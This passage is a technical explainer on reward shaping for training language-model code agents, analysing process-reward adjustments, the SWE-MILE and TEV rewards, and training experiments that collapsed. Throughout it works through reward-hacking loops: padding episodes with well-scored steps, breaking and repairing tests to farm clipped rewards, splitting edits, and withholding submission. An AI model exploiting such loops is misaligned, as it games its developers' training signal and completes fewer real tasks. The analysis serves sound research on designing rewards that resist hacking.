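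Discounting makes it impractical to wait many steps before deducting a score. To cancel a score d steps later, the deduction has to be γ^(−d) times as large. At γ = 0.99, this factor is about 2.7 after 100 steps and more than 10¹⁹ after 4,500, the length of the longest episode in the tests on Montezuma's Revenge. In those tests, agents that received all deductions at the end of the episode quickly learned to stand still and never earned any points. With γ = 1, which is common for language models, the deduction is the same size as the score regardless of the delay.

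### Subtracting the mean of the attempt

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapted matching to PRMs with an even simpler rule. With γ = 1, they subtract the mean step score of the whole attempt from every step:

F′_t = F_t − F̄

Suppose two attempts at an issue start with the same three actions: open the right file, reproduce the crash and read the function. The PRM scores each action +1. In the first attempt, the agent then makes an unusual edit that fixes the bug, but the PRM wrongly scores it −1. In the second, the agent reads the function again, which the PRM scores +1, and the bug remains. The grader runs after the fourth action.

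| | Fixes the bug | Reads the function again |
|---|---|---|
| PRM scores | +1, +1, +1, −1 | +1, +1, +1, +1 |
| Outcome reward | 1 | 0 |
| Return with the raw scores | 3 | 4 |
| Mean score | 0.5 | 1 |
| Adjusted scores | +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, −1.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Sum of the adjusted scores | 0 | 0 |
| Return with the adjusted scores | 1 | 0 |

With the raw scores, the failed attempt has the higher return. After the subtraction, every attempt's return equals its outcome reward, so all policies keep their ranking, however inaccurate the PRM is. The agent can't gain by adding steps either, because the adjusted scores of a 100-step attempt also add up to zero.

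The method's main drawback is that the PRM, like any other potential-based reward, has no effect if the training algorithm uses only the total return of each attempt, as the basic version of GRPO does.

The scores do affect an algorithm that credits each step with the rewards from that step onward, but the guarantee no longer covers what the algorithm optimizes. In the example, the fix receives −1.5 + 1 = −0.5 at the fourth step, while reading the function again receives 0, so training would favour reading. The fix lowers the mean, which raises the adjusted scores of the first three steps by 0.5 each. Those 1.5 points cancel the fix's −1.5 in the total, but the algorithm doesn't credit them to the fix because they belong to earlier steps.

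In general, if k steps came before the current one, the adjusted scores from this step onward add up to k times the final mean minus the sum of the k earlier scores. The agent can't change the earlier scores, but it can still raise the mean. The 2024 version of matching ruled this out by forbidding deductions before the corresponding score. The 2026 version drops that condition. (Group normalization doesn't help, since the adjusted scores already have a mean of zero across the group.)

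Deducting everything at the last step avoids the bias. In the example, both fourth actions receive −3 from the scores, so the fix earns −2 and reading again earns −3. But the scores add the same amount to the return of every action in a given state, so the average update is again the same as without the PRM. Only an algorithm that updates its value estimates after individual steps can benefit from the earlier feedback.

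### Adjusting only the scores that change the optimum

Forbes and colleagues gave an example in 2025 of how much matching can discard. If the extra reward is a second copy of the task reward, it leaves the optimal policies unchanged and indicates which actions are better. Matching would still deduct it later, making the total extra reward independent of the agent's actions.

Their alternative, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes a score only where it would alter the agent's preference. Write V_E and Q_E for the state and action values under the task reward, and V_I for the state value under the step scores. The method calculates

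Ω = V_E(s) − Q_E(s, a) + V_I(s) − γV_I(s′) − F

Ω is how far the action's combined value falls short of the state's. If the action is suboptimal for the task, the method adds min(0, Ω − ε) to its score, for a small positive ε. This lowers the score only if the action would otherwise look as good as the best one. If the action is optimal for the task, the method adds max(0, Ω), which raises the score only if the action would otherwise look worse than the others.

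With exact optimal values, this directly satisfies the condition that Skalse and colleagues derived for a known environment, but a designer who knew those values would have little need for a PRM. The practical version uses networks to estimate the current policy's values, and its proof assumes that training will not settle on a policy if changing a single action would produce a clearly preferable one.

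On Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS outperformed matching and the fading method. A variant that introduced the adjustments gradually, once the value estimates had become more accurate, also beat the unadjusted exploration bonus. This last difference was statistically significant, but not strongly so (p = 0.038, 20 runs per method).

The 2026 version for language models needs no value networks. Forbes and colleagues compare complete attempts instead. For each state, let U* be the highest sum of PRM scores from there onward in a successful attempt, or zero if that sum is negative. If U is the corresponding sum for the attempt in question, the adjustment to the current step is

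- min(0, 1 + U* − U − ε) if the attempt fails
- max(0, U* − U) if it succeeds

The first rule keeps a failed attempt just below the best successful one, which earns 1 + U*. The second raises every successful attempt to at least that level. In the earlier example, the successful attempt's PRM total from the first step is 2, so U* = 2 and its return stays at 3. The failed attempt's total is 4, which the method cuts to just under 3.

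Unlike matching, this method lets the sum of the scores differ between attempts, so even an algorithm that uses only total returns can learn from the scores. If every attempt fails, for example, the agent can still learn to prefer the ones with higher scores. But the guarantee is weaker, because a failure may receive almost as high a return as a success.

Suppose U* = 2 and one policy solves an issue 60% of the time, with a PRM total of 0 when it fails. Its average return is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Another policy solves the issue 40% of the time but pads its failed attempts with well-scored steps until they reach the limit, so its average return is almost 3. A policy that always succeeds would still be optimal, but the second policy now ranks above the first despite solving the issue less often.

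For code agents, even the optimum may change. The 2026 version assumes that the agent's own text fully determines the next state. This holds for a written chain of reasoning, but the output of a command can vary, and a flaky test can fail a correct patch. If the best possible policy succeeds 90% of the time and has a PRM total of 0 otherwise, it averages 2.7, while a policy that always fails but takes enough well-scored steps averages almost 3.

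### A check on recorded answers

Forbes and colleagues tested their two methods, along with delta, on the VersaPRM dataset. It contains about 84,000 attempts at 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a question-answering benchmark that covers many subjects. Each line of reasoning has a label of +1 or −1, and each final answer is marked right or wrong. For every question, they added the outcome reward to the step scores and found the attempt with the highest return. They then sorted all the attempts into four groups:

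- *True positives* have the right answer and the highest return for their question.
- *False negatives* have the right answer but a lower return.
- *False positives* have the wrong answer and the highest return.
- *True negatives* have the wrong answer and a lower return.

| Group | Original labels | Delta | Mean subtraction | ADOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 7.4% | 51.6% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
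| False negatives | 44.8% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| False positives | 3.2% | 13.5% | 0% | 0% |
| True negatives | 44.6% | 34.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |

With the original labels, about 86% of the correct answers had less than the highest return. Some of these may have scored below longer correct answers rather than wrong ones, because the raw total grows with the number of good steps. Penalizing shorter correct solutions still changes the set of optimal policies. The false positives, 3.2% of attempts, are more serious because training could favour a wrong answer.

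Delta almost eliminates the false negatives but has more false positives. With these labels, its return is usually the label of the first step plus the outcome reward, so an attempt with a good first step scores 2 if its answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. A wrong answer can therefore rank first only if no right answer to that question has a good first step. Many of delta's false positives probably come from questions that every recorded attempt got wrong, where several wrong answers can tie for first place. In those cases, delta rewards a good first step without ranking a wrong answer above a right one.

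The zeros for the two new methods follow from their formulas. For example, after mean subtraction, an attempt's return is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, whatever the labels. The check shows that the original labels and delta can reward the wrong attempts, and that the new methods remove this problem from the total returns. Forbes and colleagues analysed existing answers and did not train a model on the adjusted scores. The dataset also contains no code agents, whose attempts are often much longer and whose actions can have unpredictable results.

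## Two published code-agent rewards checked against the theorem

Two papers published in 2026 use potential differences to train agents and cite the 1999 theorem. SWE-MILE, by Cui and colleagues, tracks which files an agent has read and which tests its edits have fixed. TEV, from Adobe Research and UCLA, tracks how much of a multi-stage job an agent has completed. Both keep the potential at the end of an episode instead of setting it to zero, and neither paper claims that its reward meets the theorem's conditions. The worked examples below are derived from the published formulas and show what each formula favours, not behaviour that the researchers observed.

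### SWE-MILE's potential

SWE-MILE's potential has two parts. The first, navigation potential, measures how much of the relevant code the agent has seen. The relevant files come from annotations in the training data or from the developers' fix. Each file scores 0 at first, 0.2 once its path appears in the agent's search results, and 1 once the agent has seen its contents. A file's score never falls, and the navigation potential is the average score of the relevant files.

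Verification potential measures the state of the tests:

Φ_test = p − 0.1 × [any regression] − 0.5b

Here p is the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, and b is the share of pass-to-pass tests that now fail. The bracket equals 1 if at least one pass-to-pass test fails and 0 otherwise, so a single broken test counts even among hundreds. To measure p and b, the training software repeats each edit in a second copy of the repository and runs the tests there while the agent continues to work.

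The full potential is

Φ = 0.05Φ_nav + 0.2Φ_test

It ranges from −0.12, when the agent has seen nothing relevant and broken every working test, to 0.25 for a complete fix after reading all the relevant files. The step reward r is the change in Φ. The score for action t also includes a share of the rewards for later actions, which Cui and colleagues call backward credit:

C_t = r_t + 0.2 × (0.9r_(t+1) + 0.9²r_(t+2) + …)

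A badly formatted tool call incurs a further penalty of 0.25. The algorithm adds C_t to the outcome advantage, which is the attempt's outcome reward minus the average for the other 15 attempts at the same issue.

The table applies the formula to a short attempt at an issue whose fix involves one file.

| Action | Φ afterwards | Step reward r | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search finds the file's path | 0.01 | +0.01 | 0.046 |
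| Read the file | 0.05 | +0.04 | 0.072 |
| Reproduce the crash | 0.05 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Edit that fixes every test | 0.25 | +0.20 | 0.200 |
| Submit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Reproducing the crash changes neither part of the potential, so its score comes entirely from the edit that follows. Under potential-based shaping, submitting would earn −0.25 because Φ would drop to zero.

### Four departures from the theorem

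The score is easier to compare with the theorem in another form. Substituting the potentials into the formula for C and collecting terms gives, for every action except the last,

C_t = 0.82Φ_t + 0.18Φ_later − Φ_(t−1)

where Φ_later is a weighted average of the potentials after all later actions. The weights shrink by a tenth with each step, and the final state takes whatever weight remains. An action's score therefore depends mostly on the potential immediately after it.

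The difference has no discount, which is correct if the goal is to solve as many issues as possible, since that goal has γ = 1. The 0.9 in the backward credit only controls how far credit spreads. If the agent's return had a discount of 0.9, the missing factor would add at most 0.025 per step.

The terminal potential, Φ_T, isn't zero. If every action received full credit for all later changes, without the factors 0.2 and 0.9, its score would be Φ_T − Φ_(t−1). The term Φ_(t−1) is the same for every action the agent could have taken, so training would in effect maximize the outcome reward plus Φ_T. A failed attempt that fixed all the target tests but broke one of 100 others would earn a bonus of about 0.23, compared with 0.25 for a complete fix.

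*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) analyzes a case similar to SWE-MILE's partial backward credit. It shows that summing all later shaping rewards at the matching discount only subtracts a baseline, a quantity that does not depend on the action. A steeper discount makes the estimates less noisy but biases the average update, unless the potential is the agent's true value function. SWE-MILE's weights fall from 1 for the action's own reward to 0.18 for the next one, so the same bias arises. It would disappear if Φ rose and fell in proportion to the agent's actual chance of solving the issue, but the share of passing tests is often a poor guide to that chance.

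SWE-MILE adds its scores directly to the advantage, using them as training weights, which the theorem does not cover. With full credit and a terminal potential of zero, the scores would only subtract a baseline, which can reduce noise but does not change the average update. The scores can favour one action over another on average only because SWE-MILE departs from potential-based shaping.

### A refactor that breaks tests first

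Partial backward credit works against an agent that has to make the code worse before it can make it better. Suppose an issue has four fail-to-pass tests and 100 pass-to-pass tests. The agent has read the relevant files and can choose between two edits:

- A patch fixes three of the four target tests immediately. From there, the agent solves the issue 60% of the time.
- A refactor breaks 40 of the 100 working tests. From there, the agent solves the issue 70% of the time.

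In both cases, we assume that a successful agent completes the fix in a single edit five actions later, and that an unsuccessful one makes no further progress.

The patch raises the potential by 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. The refactor changes it by 0.2 × (−0.1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = −0.06. If the refactor succeeds, the final edit earns 0.26, but only 0.2 × 0.9⁵ × 0.26 ≈ 0.03 is credited to the refactor. The refactor therefore scores about −0.03 in an attempt that solves the issue. Even if the repair came in the next action, the score would be −0.01.

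The table gives the average training weight for each edit, leaving out terms that are the same for both. As in the rest of this example, the figures come from the formula.

| Training signal | Patch | Refactor |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome alone | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Outcome plus full credit, terminal potential zero | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Outcome plus full credit, terminal potential kept | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Outcome plus SWE-MILE's score | 0.75 | 0.66 |

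Only SWE-MILE's rule favours the patch. For the refactor to have the higher weight, it would have to lead to success at least 79% of the time. The terminal potential is not to blame here, since keeping it with full credit still favours the refactor. (The calculation ignores SWE-MILE's practice of discarding an issue when all 16 attempts pass or all fail.)

This effect is limited because Φ stays between −0.12 and 0.25. Apart from the penalty for bad formatting, the scores of two actions in the same state can therefore differ by at most 0.37. If one action raises the chance of success by over 0.37 more than another, it has the higher average weight. The earlier bonus for running tests had no such limit because it grew with the length of the episode.

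SWE-MILE also changes the outcome reward. When an attempt runs out of turns or context but its edits pass the required tests, the reward is not 1 but

t* / T

where t* is the turn at which the edits first passed and T is the total number of turns. Cui and colleagues use this to discourage unnecessary steps after a fix. A fix at turn 60 of 200 earns 0.3 if the agent never submits it, while a fix at turn 180 earns 0.9. An agent that fixes every issue by turn 60 but never submits therefore ranks below one that fixes and submits only 40%. A policy that always fixes the issue and submits it still earns the maximum of 1, so it remains optimal.

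### Breaking and repairing tests

Cui and colleagues write that potential differences "naturally prevent reward hacking". Their example is an agent that deliberately breaks working code to collect a reward for repairing it. The formula supports this claim for issue resolution, because the step rewards for a break and its repair cancel. With backward credit, a break that lowers the potential by d scores at best −0.82d, so training discourages it. But the score depends only on the test results, so it penalizes a deliberate break and the first step of a useful refactor in the same way.

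For tasks in which the agent writes a whole repository, SWE-MILE's potential is instead the number of passing acceptance tests minus the number passing at the start. A task can have hundreds or thousands of these tests, so Cui and colleagues limit the effect of large jumps by clipping each change to between −6 and +3 tests and multiplying the result by 0.1. They set the lower limit further from zero so that regressions would still carry a stronger penalty.

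Clipping stops the changes from cancelling. In the table, an agent breaks ten tests at once and then repairs them a few at a time. The last column includes backward credit and assumes that no later action changes the tests.

| Action | Change in tests | Reward without clipping | Reward with clipping | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break ten tests | −10 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.44 |
| Repair three | +3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.42 |
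| Repair three | +3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.37 |
| Repair three | +3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.32 |
| Repair one | +1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.10 |
| Sum of rewards | 0 | 0 | +0.4 | |

The code is back where it started, but the agent has collected a reward of 0.4. Breaking n tests at once and repairing them at most three at a time earns 0.1 × (n − 6) for any n above 6. If a developer used these clipped differences as rewards with γ = 1, an agent with 500 turns could repeat the five-action cycle 100 times and earn 40.

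Changing the clipping limits would not solve the problem. *ViStep-RL* (2026) proves that a reward based on progress before and after a step adds up to zero around every cycle if and only if it is a difference h(after) − h(before) for some function h. A clipped difference doesn't have this form when changes can exceed the limits. With limits of −3 and +3, the cycle in the table would earn 0.7 instead of 0.4.

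Because of how SWE-MILE uses the scores, the cycle is less attractive than its total suggests. The break scores −0.44, so training makes that action less likely. Its score stays negative however many tests the agent breaks and however it repairs them. Later rewards are at most 0.3 each, so the backward credit can't exceed 0.2 × 0.3 × 9 = 0.54, which is less than the penalty of 0.6. The margin is small, though. With a backward-credit weight of 0.25 instead of 0.2, the limit would be 0.675, and a break followed by enough small repairs could have a positive score.

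An agent that breaks code by accident usually loses reward too. Suppose it introduces a syntax error into a file that 200 tests depend on and corrects it in the next edit. The clip limits the penalty for the break to 0.6 and the reward for the correction to 0.3, so the agent loses 0.3 overall. It can gain reward overall only if it repairs the damage over several edits.

An agent could more plausibly exploit the clip by splitting honest work into smaller edits. A single edit that makes 30 new tests pass earns 0.3, the same as one that makes three pass, but ten edits of three tests each earn 3.0 in total. The training weights also favour splitting, since the first of the ten small edits scores 0.63 if the others follow immediately, compared with 0.3 for the single large edit.

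SWE-MILE has a partial safeguard against both. When consecutive edits change exactly the same files, the software may test only the final result and divide the net change evenly among the edits. Breaking and repairing one file within such a group therefore earns nothing. This merging saves time but was not designed to stop the cycle, and an agent could avoid it by alternating between files. In a run that Cui and colleagues measured, merging reduced the number of test runs per attempt by about three, to about 27.

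*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the same flaw in its own clipped reward. A cycle of breaking, repairing and rechecking one condition in a chain of three earns 0.3, so the paper does not claim policy invariance. In training, only 1.2% to 1.5% of 57,600 attempts at tasks in ALFWorld, the household game, contained such a cycle. On average, clipping removed slightly more credit than it added, so the agents did not learn to exploit it. The models were small and the episodes were short. Cui and colleagues give no comparable count for SWE-MILE.

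Removing the penalties altogether had a clearer effect. When *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping* rewarded only progress, rewarded events per episode rose from 8.6 in the first half of training to 17.3 in the second, while the success rate fell from 17% to 14%.

### TEV's progress reward

*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on long command-line jobs in seven domains, including software engineering. One such job is rebuilding a sales database from damaged files. The training software first generates a complete, correct solution and then derives the damaged files from it, so it can compare the agent's workspace with the correct result at any stage.

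The potential is a weighted sum of checks, with weights that add up to 1:

Φ(s) = Σ w_v c̃_v(s)

For each check v, c̃_v is the lowest score among that check and all the checks it depends on. In the database task, links between tables depend on the tables, so if a table is only half correct, a check on its links earns at most half credit, even if the links look right. Φ is 0 for the untouched workspace and reaches 1 only when the final grader would accept the result.

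The reward for an attempt is

R = [pass] + 0.25Φ(s_T)

where [pass] is 1 if the agent submits a correct result and 0 otherwise. A passing attempt always earns 1.25. A failed one earns at most 0.25, and so does an attempt that runs out of turns or context before submitting.

Hu and colleagues keep the terminal potential on purpose. If it were zero, all failed attempts would have the same total reward, and GRPO would get no training signal from a task that the agent never solves. An agent that passes 5% of the time fails all eight attempts in a group about 66% of the time. They examined 24 groups of eight attempts at versions of the database task. No attempt passed, but every group contained attempts with different final potentials.

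TEV also gives credit to individual turns, but it does so differently from SWE-MILE. The return from turn t onward includes every later change in full, so it equals

[pass] + 0.25 × (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_(t−1)))

The last term depends only on what happened before the turn, so it does not favour any action. A temporary break carries no net penalty if the agent repairs it before the episode ends. Applying TEV's rule to the earlier choice of edits, with Φ as the share of target tests that pass, gives the patch an average weight of 0.825 and the refactor 0.875. The rule therefore favours the refactor, which succeeds more often.

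### When a bounded bonus reverses the ranking

Every passing attempt earns more than every failed one under TEV's reward. This does not guarantee that a policy that passes more often has the higher average reward. The following two policies are a derived example:

- Policy A passes 50% of the time and otherwise makes no progress. Its average reward is 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625.
- Policy B passes 45% of the time and otherwise reaches a potential of 0.9. Its average reward is 0.45 × 1.25 + 0.55 × 0.25 × 0.9 ≈ 0.686.

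Training on this reward would favour B, although it passes less often.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the less successful policy can rank higher, but only if the gap in pass rates is below 0.2 and its failures end much closer to completion than the other policy's.

The possible loss is smaller when the better policy passes often. Suppose the better policy passes with probability p and the worse one with probability q. The better policy earns at least 1.25p. The worse one earns at most 1.25q + 0.25(1 − q) = q + 0.25. A reversal therefore requires

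p − q < 0.25 × (1 − p)

The table gives the pass rate that the worse policy must exceed in the extreme case where its failed attempts almost complete the task and the better policy's failed attempts make no progress.

| Pass rate of the better policy | Pass rate the worse policy must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | No reversal possible |
| 90% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 20% | 0% |

If some available policy passes with certainty, it earns 1.25, the highest reward any attempt can receive. A policy that sometimes fails earns less on average, so the optimal policies are exactly those that always pass, with or without the bonus. The bonus doesn't change which policies are optimal in this case because it has an upper limit and every passing attempt receives the maximum. The shaping theorem doesn't provide this guarantee, because the bonus adds different totals to different attempts and so is not potential-based.

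If no available policy always passes, the bonus can change which policy is best. This is usually the case in training, especially at the start. An untrained 27-billion-parameter model fully solved only 3.2% of TEV's tasks. If its other attempts made no progress, its average reward would be 0.04. A policy that never passed but reached an average potential of 0.2 would earn 0.05. Hu and colleagues accept this risk because the bonus is meant to reward partial progress. They also point out that they evaluate agents by pass rate, so any serious distortion would appear in the results.

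They describe this as a problem with stochastic policies, which choose some actions at random, but it can also affect a deterministic agent that trains on many tasks. Suppose one agent solves half of the tasks and makes no progress on the rest, while another solves 45% and nearly completes the others. Their average rewards are again 0.625 and 0.686. An agent with unlimited capacity could learn the best approach to each task separately, but a real network may have to give up some successes on one kind of task to make more progress on another.

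A reward can rank every pass above every failure and still favour a less reliable policy over one that always passes. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adjusts a code agent's rewards using the agent's own judgments of its attempts. The adjustment can raise or lower the reward for a pass by up to a₁ and for a failure by up to a₀, with limits that keep every pass above every failure. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure 0 before adjustment, and both limits are 0.2. An approach that always passes but always gets the lowest score earns 0.8. Another approach passes 90% of the time, with the highest score for its passes and the lowest for its failures, and averages 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.06. When both approaches appear in the same group of attempts, training would favour the less reliable one. TEV avoids this problem because all passing attempts earn the same amount.

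Capping the bonus does not limit its influence on a training update either. When every attempt in a group fails, group normalization cancels the factor of 0.25, as with the small heuristic bonus in the earlier group of ten failed attempts. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tests a difference-form reward for predicting the next observation. The reward could change an attempt's return by at most a small fixed amount, yet every run that kept the reward and left normalization unmodified failed, and making the coefficient ten times smaller did not help.

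Hu and colleagues cite this result and argue that their own bonus is safe because Φ measures exact progress towards a known solution. This argument depends on Φ being accurate, which the 1999 theorem does not require. The argument would be much weaker for a PRM that estimates progress on an issue without access to the solution.

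## Controlled training experiments that vary the reward

A formula can show which policies a reward favours, but a training algorithm may learn a different one. To check, researchers can train several agents on the same task with the same model and change only the reward. A code-repair experiment added step rewards to the outcome reward. An experiment on household tasks added a difference-form reward and varied how the algorithm normalized it. In both experiments, the success rate fell to about zero, although neither reward made failing the task optimal.

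### Eight step rewards in code repair

A small student project in 2026 trained a controller to repair short Python programs from HumanEval+, a set of programming problems with extensive tests. At each step, the controller chooses one of eight actions based on 30 numbers, which include the number of failing tests and its last three actions. Five of the actions prompt a fixed 7-billion-parameter code model for a small edit, a refactor, a new test, a critique or a revision. The other three inspect the program, run the tests or end the episode. The controller can take up to 20 actions per episode, and it receives the outcome reward of 1 only if it ends the episode while the tests pass.

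The students trained the controller with PPO under three rewards, using five runs per reward and about 4,000 actions per run. The success rates in the table are for 29 held-out problems and are averaged over the middle half of the runs.

| Reward | Success rate | Share of actions that run tests | Share of actions that terminate | Actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.736 | 8–9% | 15% | 6.4 |
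| Outcome minus a cost at the end | 0.782 | 8% | 19% | 5.2 |
| Outcome plus eight step rewards | 0.000 | 31% | 4% | 14.5 |

The penalty was 0.1 for every 2,500 tokens and 0.01 for every test run. It isn't potential-based, but it did no visible harm. It may not have helped either, since the confidence intervals for the first two rows overlap. With the step rewards, all five runs ended at exactly zero. A controller that picked actions at random solved 48% of the problems.

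Four of the eight step rewards are bonuses, and the controller can collect all of them repeatedly.

| Event | Bonus | How to collect it again |
|---|---|---|
| First test run after an edit | 0.02 | Alternate edits and test runs |
| A failing test now passes | 0.05 per test | Break tests and repair them |
| New valid test | 0.05 | Generate another test |
| New test catches the bug | 0.10 | Generate another test and leave the bug in place |

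The other four are penalties of 0.05 for a syntax error, 0.05 for terminating without testing, 0.02 for repeating an action, and 0.02 for generating redundant tests.

Like the bicycle agent's reward, the bonus for repaired tests is one-sided. It rewards the controller when the number of failing tests falls but doesn't penalize it when the number rises. If one edit breaks five tests and the next repairs them, the controller gets 0.25. The controller can't tell the code model to break something, but it can keep requesting refactors, some of which will. The bonus for catching the bug has a different flaw, because it stops as soon as the controller fixes the bug.

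An earlier version of the reward gave a bonus for every test run after an edit. The students limited this bonus to the first test run after each edit, but the controller still failed every time. That makes sense given the other loops, but the students did not remove the bonuses one at a time, so we can't tell which of them caused the failures.

### Finishing would have earned more

To check whether the bonuses made it optimal never to finish, we can compare three policies with γ = 1. We assume that every new test catches the bug and earns 0.15, less 0.02 for repeating the action. This overstates the reward for padding because it ignores the penalty for redundant tests. We also leave out the bonus for the tests that a fix repairs.

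| Policy | Step rewards | Outcome reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit, run the tests, terminate | 0.02 | 1 | 1.02 |
| Generate 20 tests and never terminate | 2.62 | 0 | 2.62 |
| Generate 17 tests, then edit, run the tests and terminate | 2.25 | 1 | 3.25 |

The step rewards change the optimal policy, since adding 17 pointless actions to a quick fix more than triples its return. But the best of the three policies still repairs the program. Finishing is better than never terminating as long as the edit works more than 37% of the time, and the code model solved 79% of these problems in a single call without any controller. Discounting would hardly affect this comparison, because the bonuses the controller gives up and the reward for finishing both come at the end of the episode.

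The same conclusion holds for the loop of breaking and repairing tests. If the code passes after 19 actions, the agent earns 1 by terminating on the twentieth and gives up the bonus for one more action. That bonus exceeds 1 only if a single edit repairs more than 20 tests.

So the moved optimum explains the long episodes, but not the success rate of zero. A controller that had maximized its reward would have padded each episode and then finished the repair, so the repairs went unfinished because the controller had not learned to maximize its reward.

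The learning curves show that four of the five runs reached success rates of about 80% to 90% on ten problems early in training, then lost the ability. The reward values suggest an explanation, which the students did not test. With 15 actions left and the bug still in place, fixing it and stopping earns about 1, while generating 15 more tests earns nearly 2. Stopping becomes the better choice only in the last seven actions or so. A small network with about 4,000 actions of experience could easily learn to avoid stopping in general before it learned this exception.

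The evaluation method may have made the result look more extreme. Late in training, terminations were 4% of actions and episodes averaged 14.5 actions, so the controller was still stopping by itself in roughly half of its episodes. It sampled its actions during training but acted deterministically in evaluation. If it always took the most probable action, it would never choose to terminate at a probability of around 4%, and it would score zero even if its code worked.

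Faulty handling of the time limit is a less likely cause. The students checked their code against *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), which documents the original PPO software. That software treats a cut-off as the end of the episode, so it gives no credit for bonuses the controller might have earned later.

The experiment is an example of how bonuses for sensible habits can lead a code agent to neglect its task, but its small scale limits what else we can infer. The programs are single functions, and the controller has about 7,000 parameters and never sees the code. A language model that reads the repository might learn to pad its run with unneeded actions and still finish the task, so its success rate would not fall. The students also did not try a potential-based version of their bonuses, so the experiment doesn't show whether that would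 have prevented the collapse.

### Why the coefficient cancels when every attempt fails

The bonuses in the code-repair experiment could add up to more than the outcome reward. Wang found a similar collapse with a step reward that could never add up to more than a hundredth of the reward for success. The agent, a language model with 4 billion parameters, played ALFWorld, the text-based household game, where success earned 10 and failure 0. Before each action, it wrote down what it expected to observe next, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A rule then compared this prediction with the actual observation and gave it a score Φ between 0 and 1. The step reward was

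r_t = λ(Φ_t − Φ_(t−1))

with λ = 0.1. The changes add up to λ(Φ_T − Φ₀), which lies between −0.1 and 0.1 however long the episode is.

Group normalization removes this limit. Suppose every attempt in a group fails, and let s_i be the total change in Φ during attempt i. The attempt's reward is then λs_i. The group's mean is λs̄, and its standard deviation is λσ_s, where s̄ and σ_s are the mean and standard deviation of the s_i. GRPO therefore computes

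Âᵢ = (λs_i − λs̄) / (λσ_s) = (s_i − s̄) / σ_s

The coefficient λ has disappeared. The table shows the advantages for a group of four attempts.

| Total change in Φ | All fail, λ = 0.1 | All fail, λ = 0.001 | Last attempt succeeds, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.34 | −1.34 | −0.58 |
| 0.4 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.58 |
| 0.6 | +0.45 | +0.45 | −0.57 |
| 0.8 | +1.34 | +1.34 | +1.73 |

When one attempt succeeds, the success accounts for nearly all of the spread in rewards, and the three failures get almost the same advantage. When all four fail, differences in prediction score account for all of the spread and produce full-sized advantages. Making λ a hundred times smaller doesn't change these advantages unless the rewards become so close together that the tiny constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero starts to matter.

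The derivation also assumes that no other reward varies much within the group. Wang's agents lost 0.1 for every invalid action, so part of the spread in rewards came from that penalty. Agents trained without the prediction reward had the same penalty and did not collapse, so the penalty alone did not cause the collapse.

The software made the amplification stronger by normalizing individual steps instead of whole attempts. It pooled all the steps of a group's four attempts, up to 200 values, before subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This raised the largest possible normalized advantage from less than 2 with four values to about 14 with 200. In groups where every attempt had failed, Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 whether λ was 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01. The agents ended with success rates of 1% or less at all three settings.

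### What removing the division did

Wang's study includes 74 training arms, meaning runs that differ in the reward, the normalization, the model or the environment. The table gives the results for the main comparison in ALFWorld. The middle column shows the average of the last six checks during training, each on 32 games, and the last column shows the final agent's result on 140 games.

| Training arm | Success late in training | Success on 140 games |
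|---|---|---|
| No step reward, standard normalization | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Step reward, standard normalization | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Step reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No step reward, no division by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Step reward, groups with only failures dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, and so did dropping the groups in which every attempt failed. The collapse therefore required the step reward, the division and groups with only failures. Dropping those groups discarded 23% to 77% of the samples at each training step, which may have slowed learning. Late in training the agent was ten points behind the baseline, but it was only about two points behind on the 140 games, so the harm may be small.

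The step reward did not measurably help in any of these arms. Without the division, agents did about as well with the step reward as without it. Most arms had only one run, and repeated runs of the same arm differed by 4 to 17 points even when training did not collapse, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence. The fall to 1% is far larger than this variation. A second run ended at 0%, and models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters also collapsed.

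The collapsed agents had learned to act predictably. Their predictions were always right, but they used all 50 actions and completed no tasks. A collapsed version of the smallest model repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21% for a healthy one, and visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode instead of 4.6. It also made far fewer invalid actions, so a developer monitoring only prediction accuracy and action validity would have seen an improvement.

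This decline reinforces itself because, as the agent succeeds less often, more groups contain only failures, and in those groups the update depends on the prediction reward. In the two runs where Wang recorded it, the share of such groups rose to 100%, at which point task success had no influence on training. Removing the division at that stage was too late for one agent, which trained for another 50 steps without it and scored zero at every check. Reducing λ to zero early in training worked, and the agent trained this way finished at 40.1%.

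Wang also tried other ways of estimating advantages with the same step reward. PPO finished at 37.5%. RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others but does not divide by a standard deviation, finished at 40.6%. REINFORCE++, which divides by the standard deviation over the whole batch of different tasks, finished at 48.4%. Only a variant that still divided by the standard deviation within each group collapsed. The original PPO software also divides advantages by a standard deviation, as ICLR Blog Track explains, but over batches that can mix episodes. PPO does not protect against rewards that are large to begin with, as the code-repair experiment shows.

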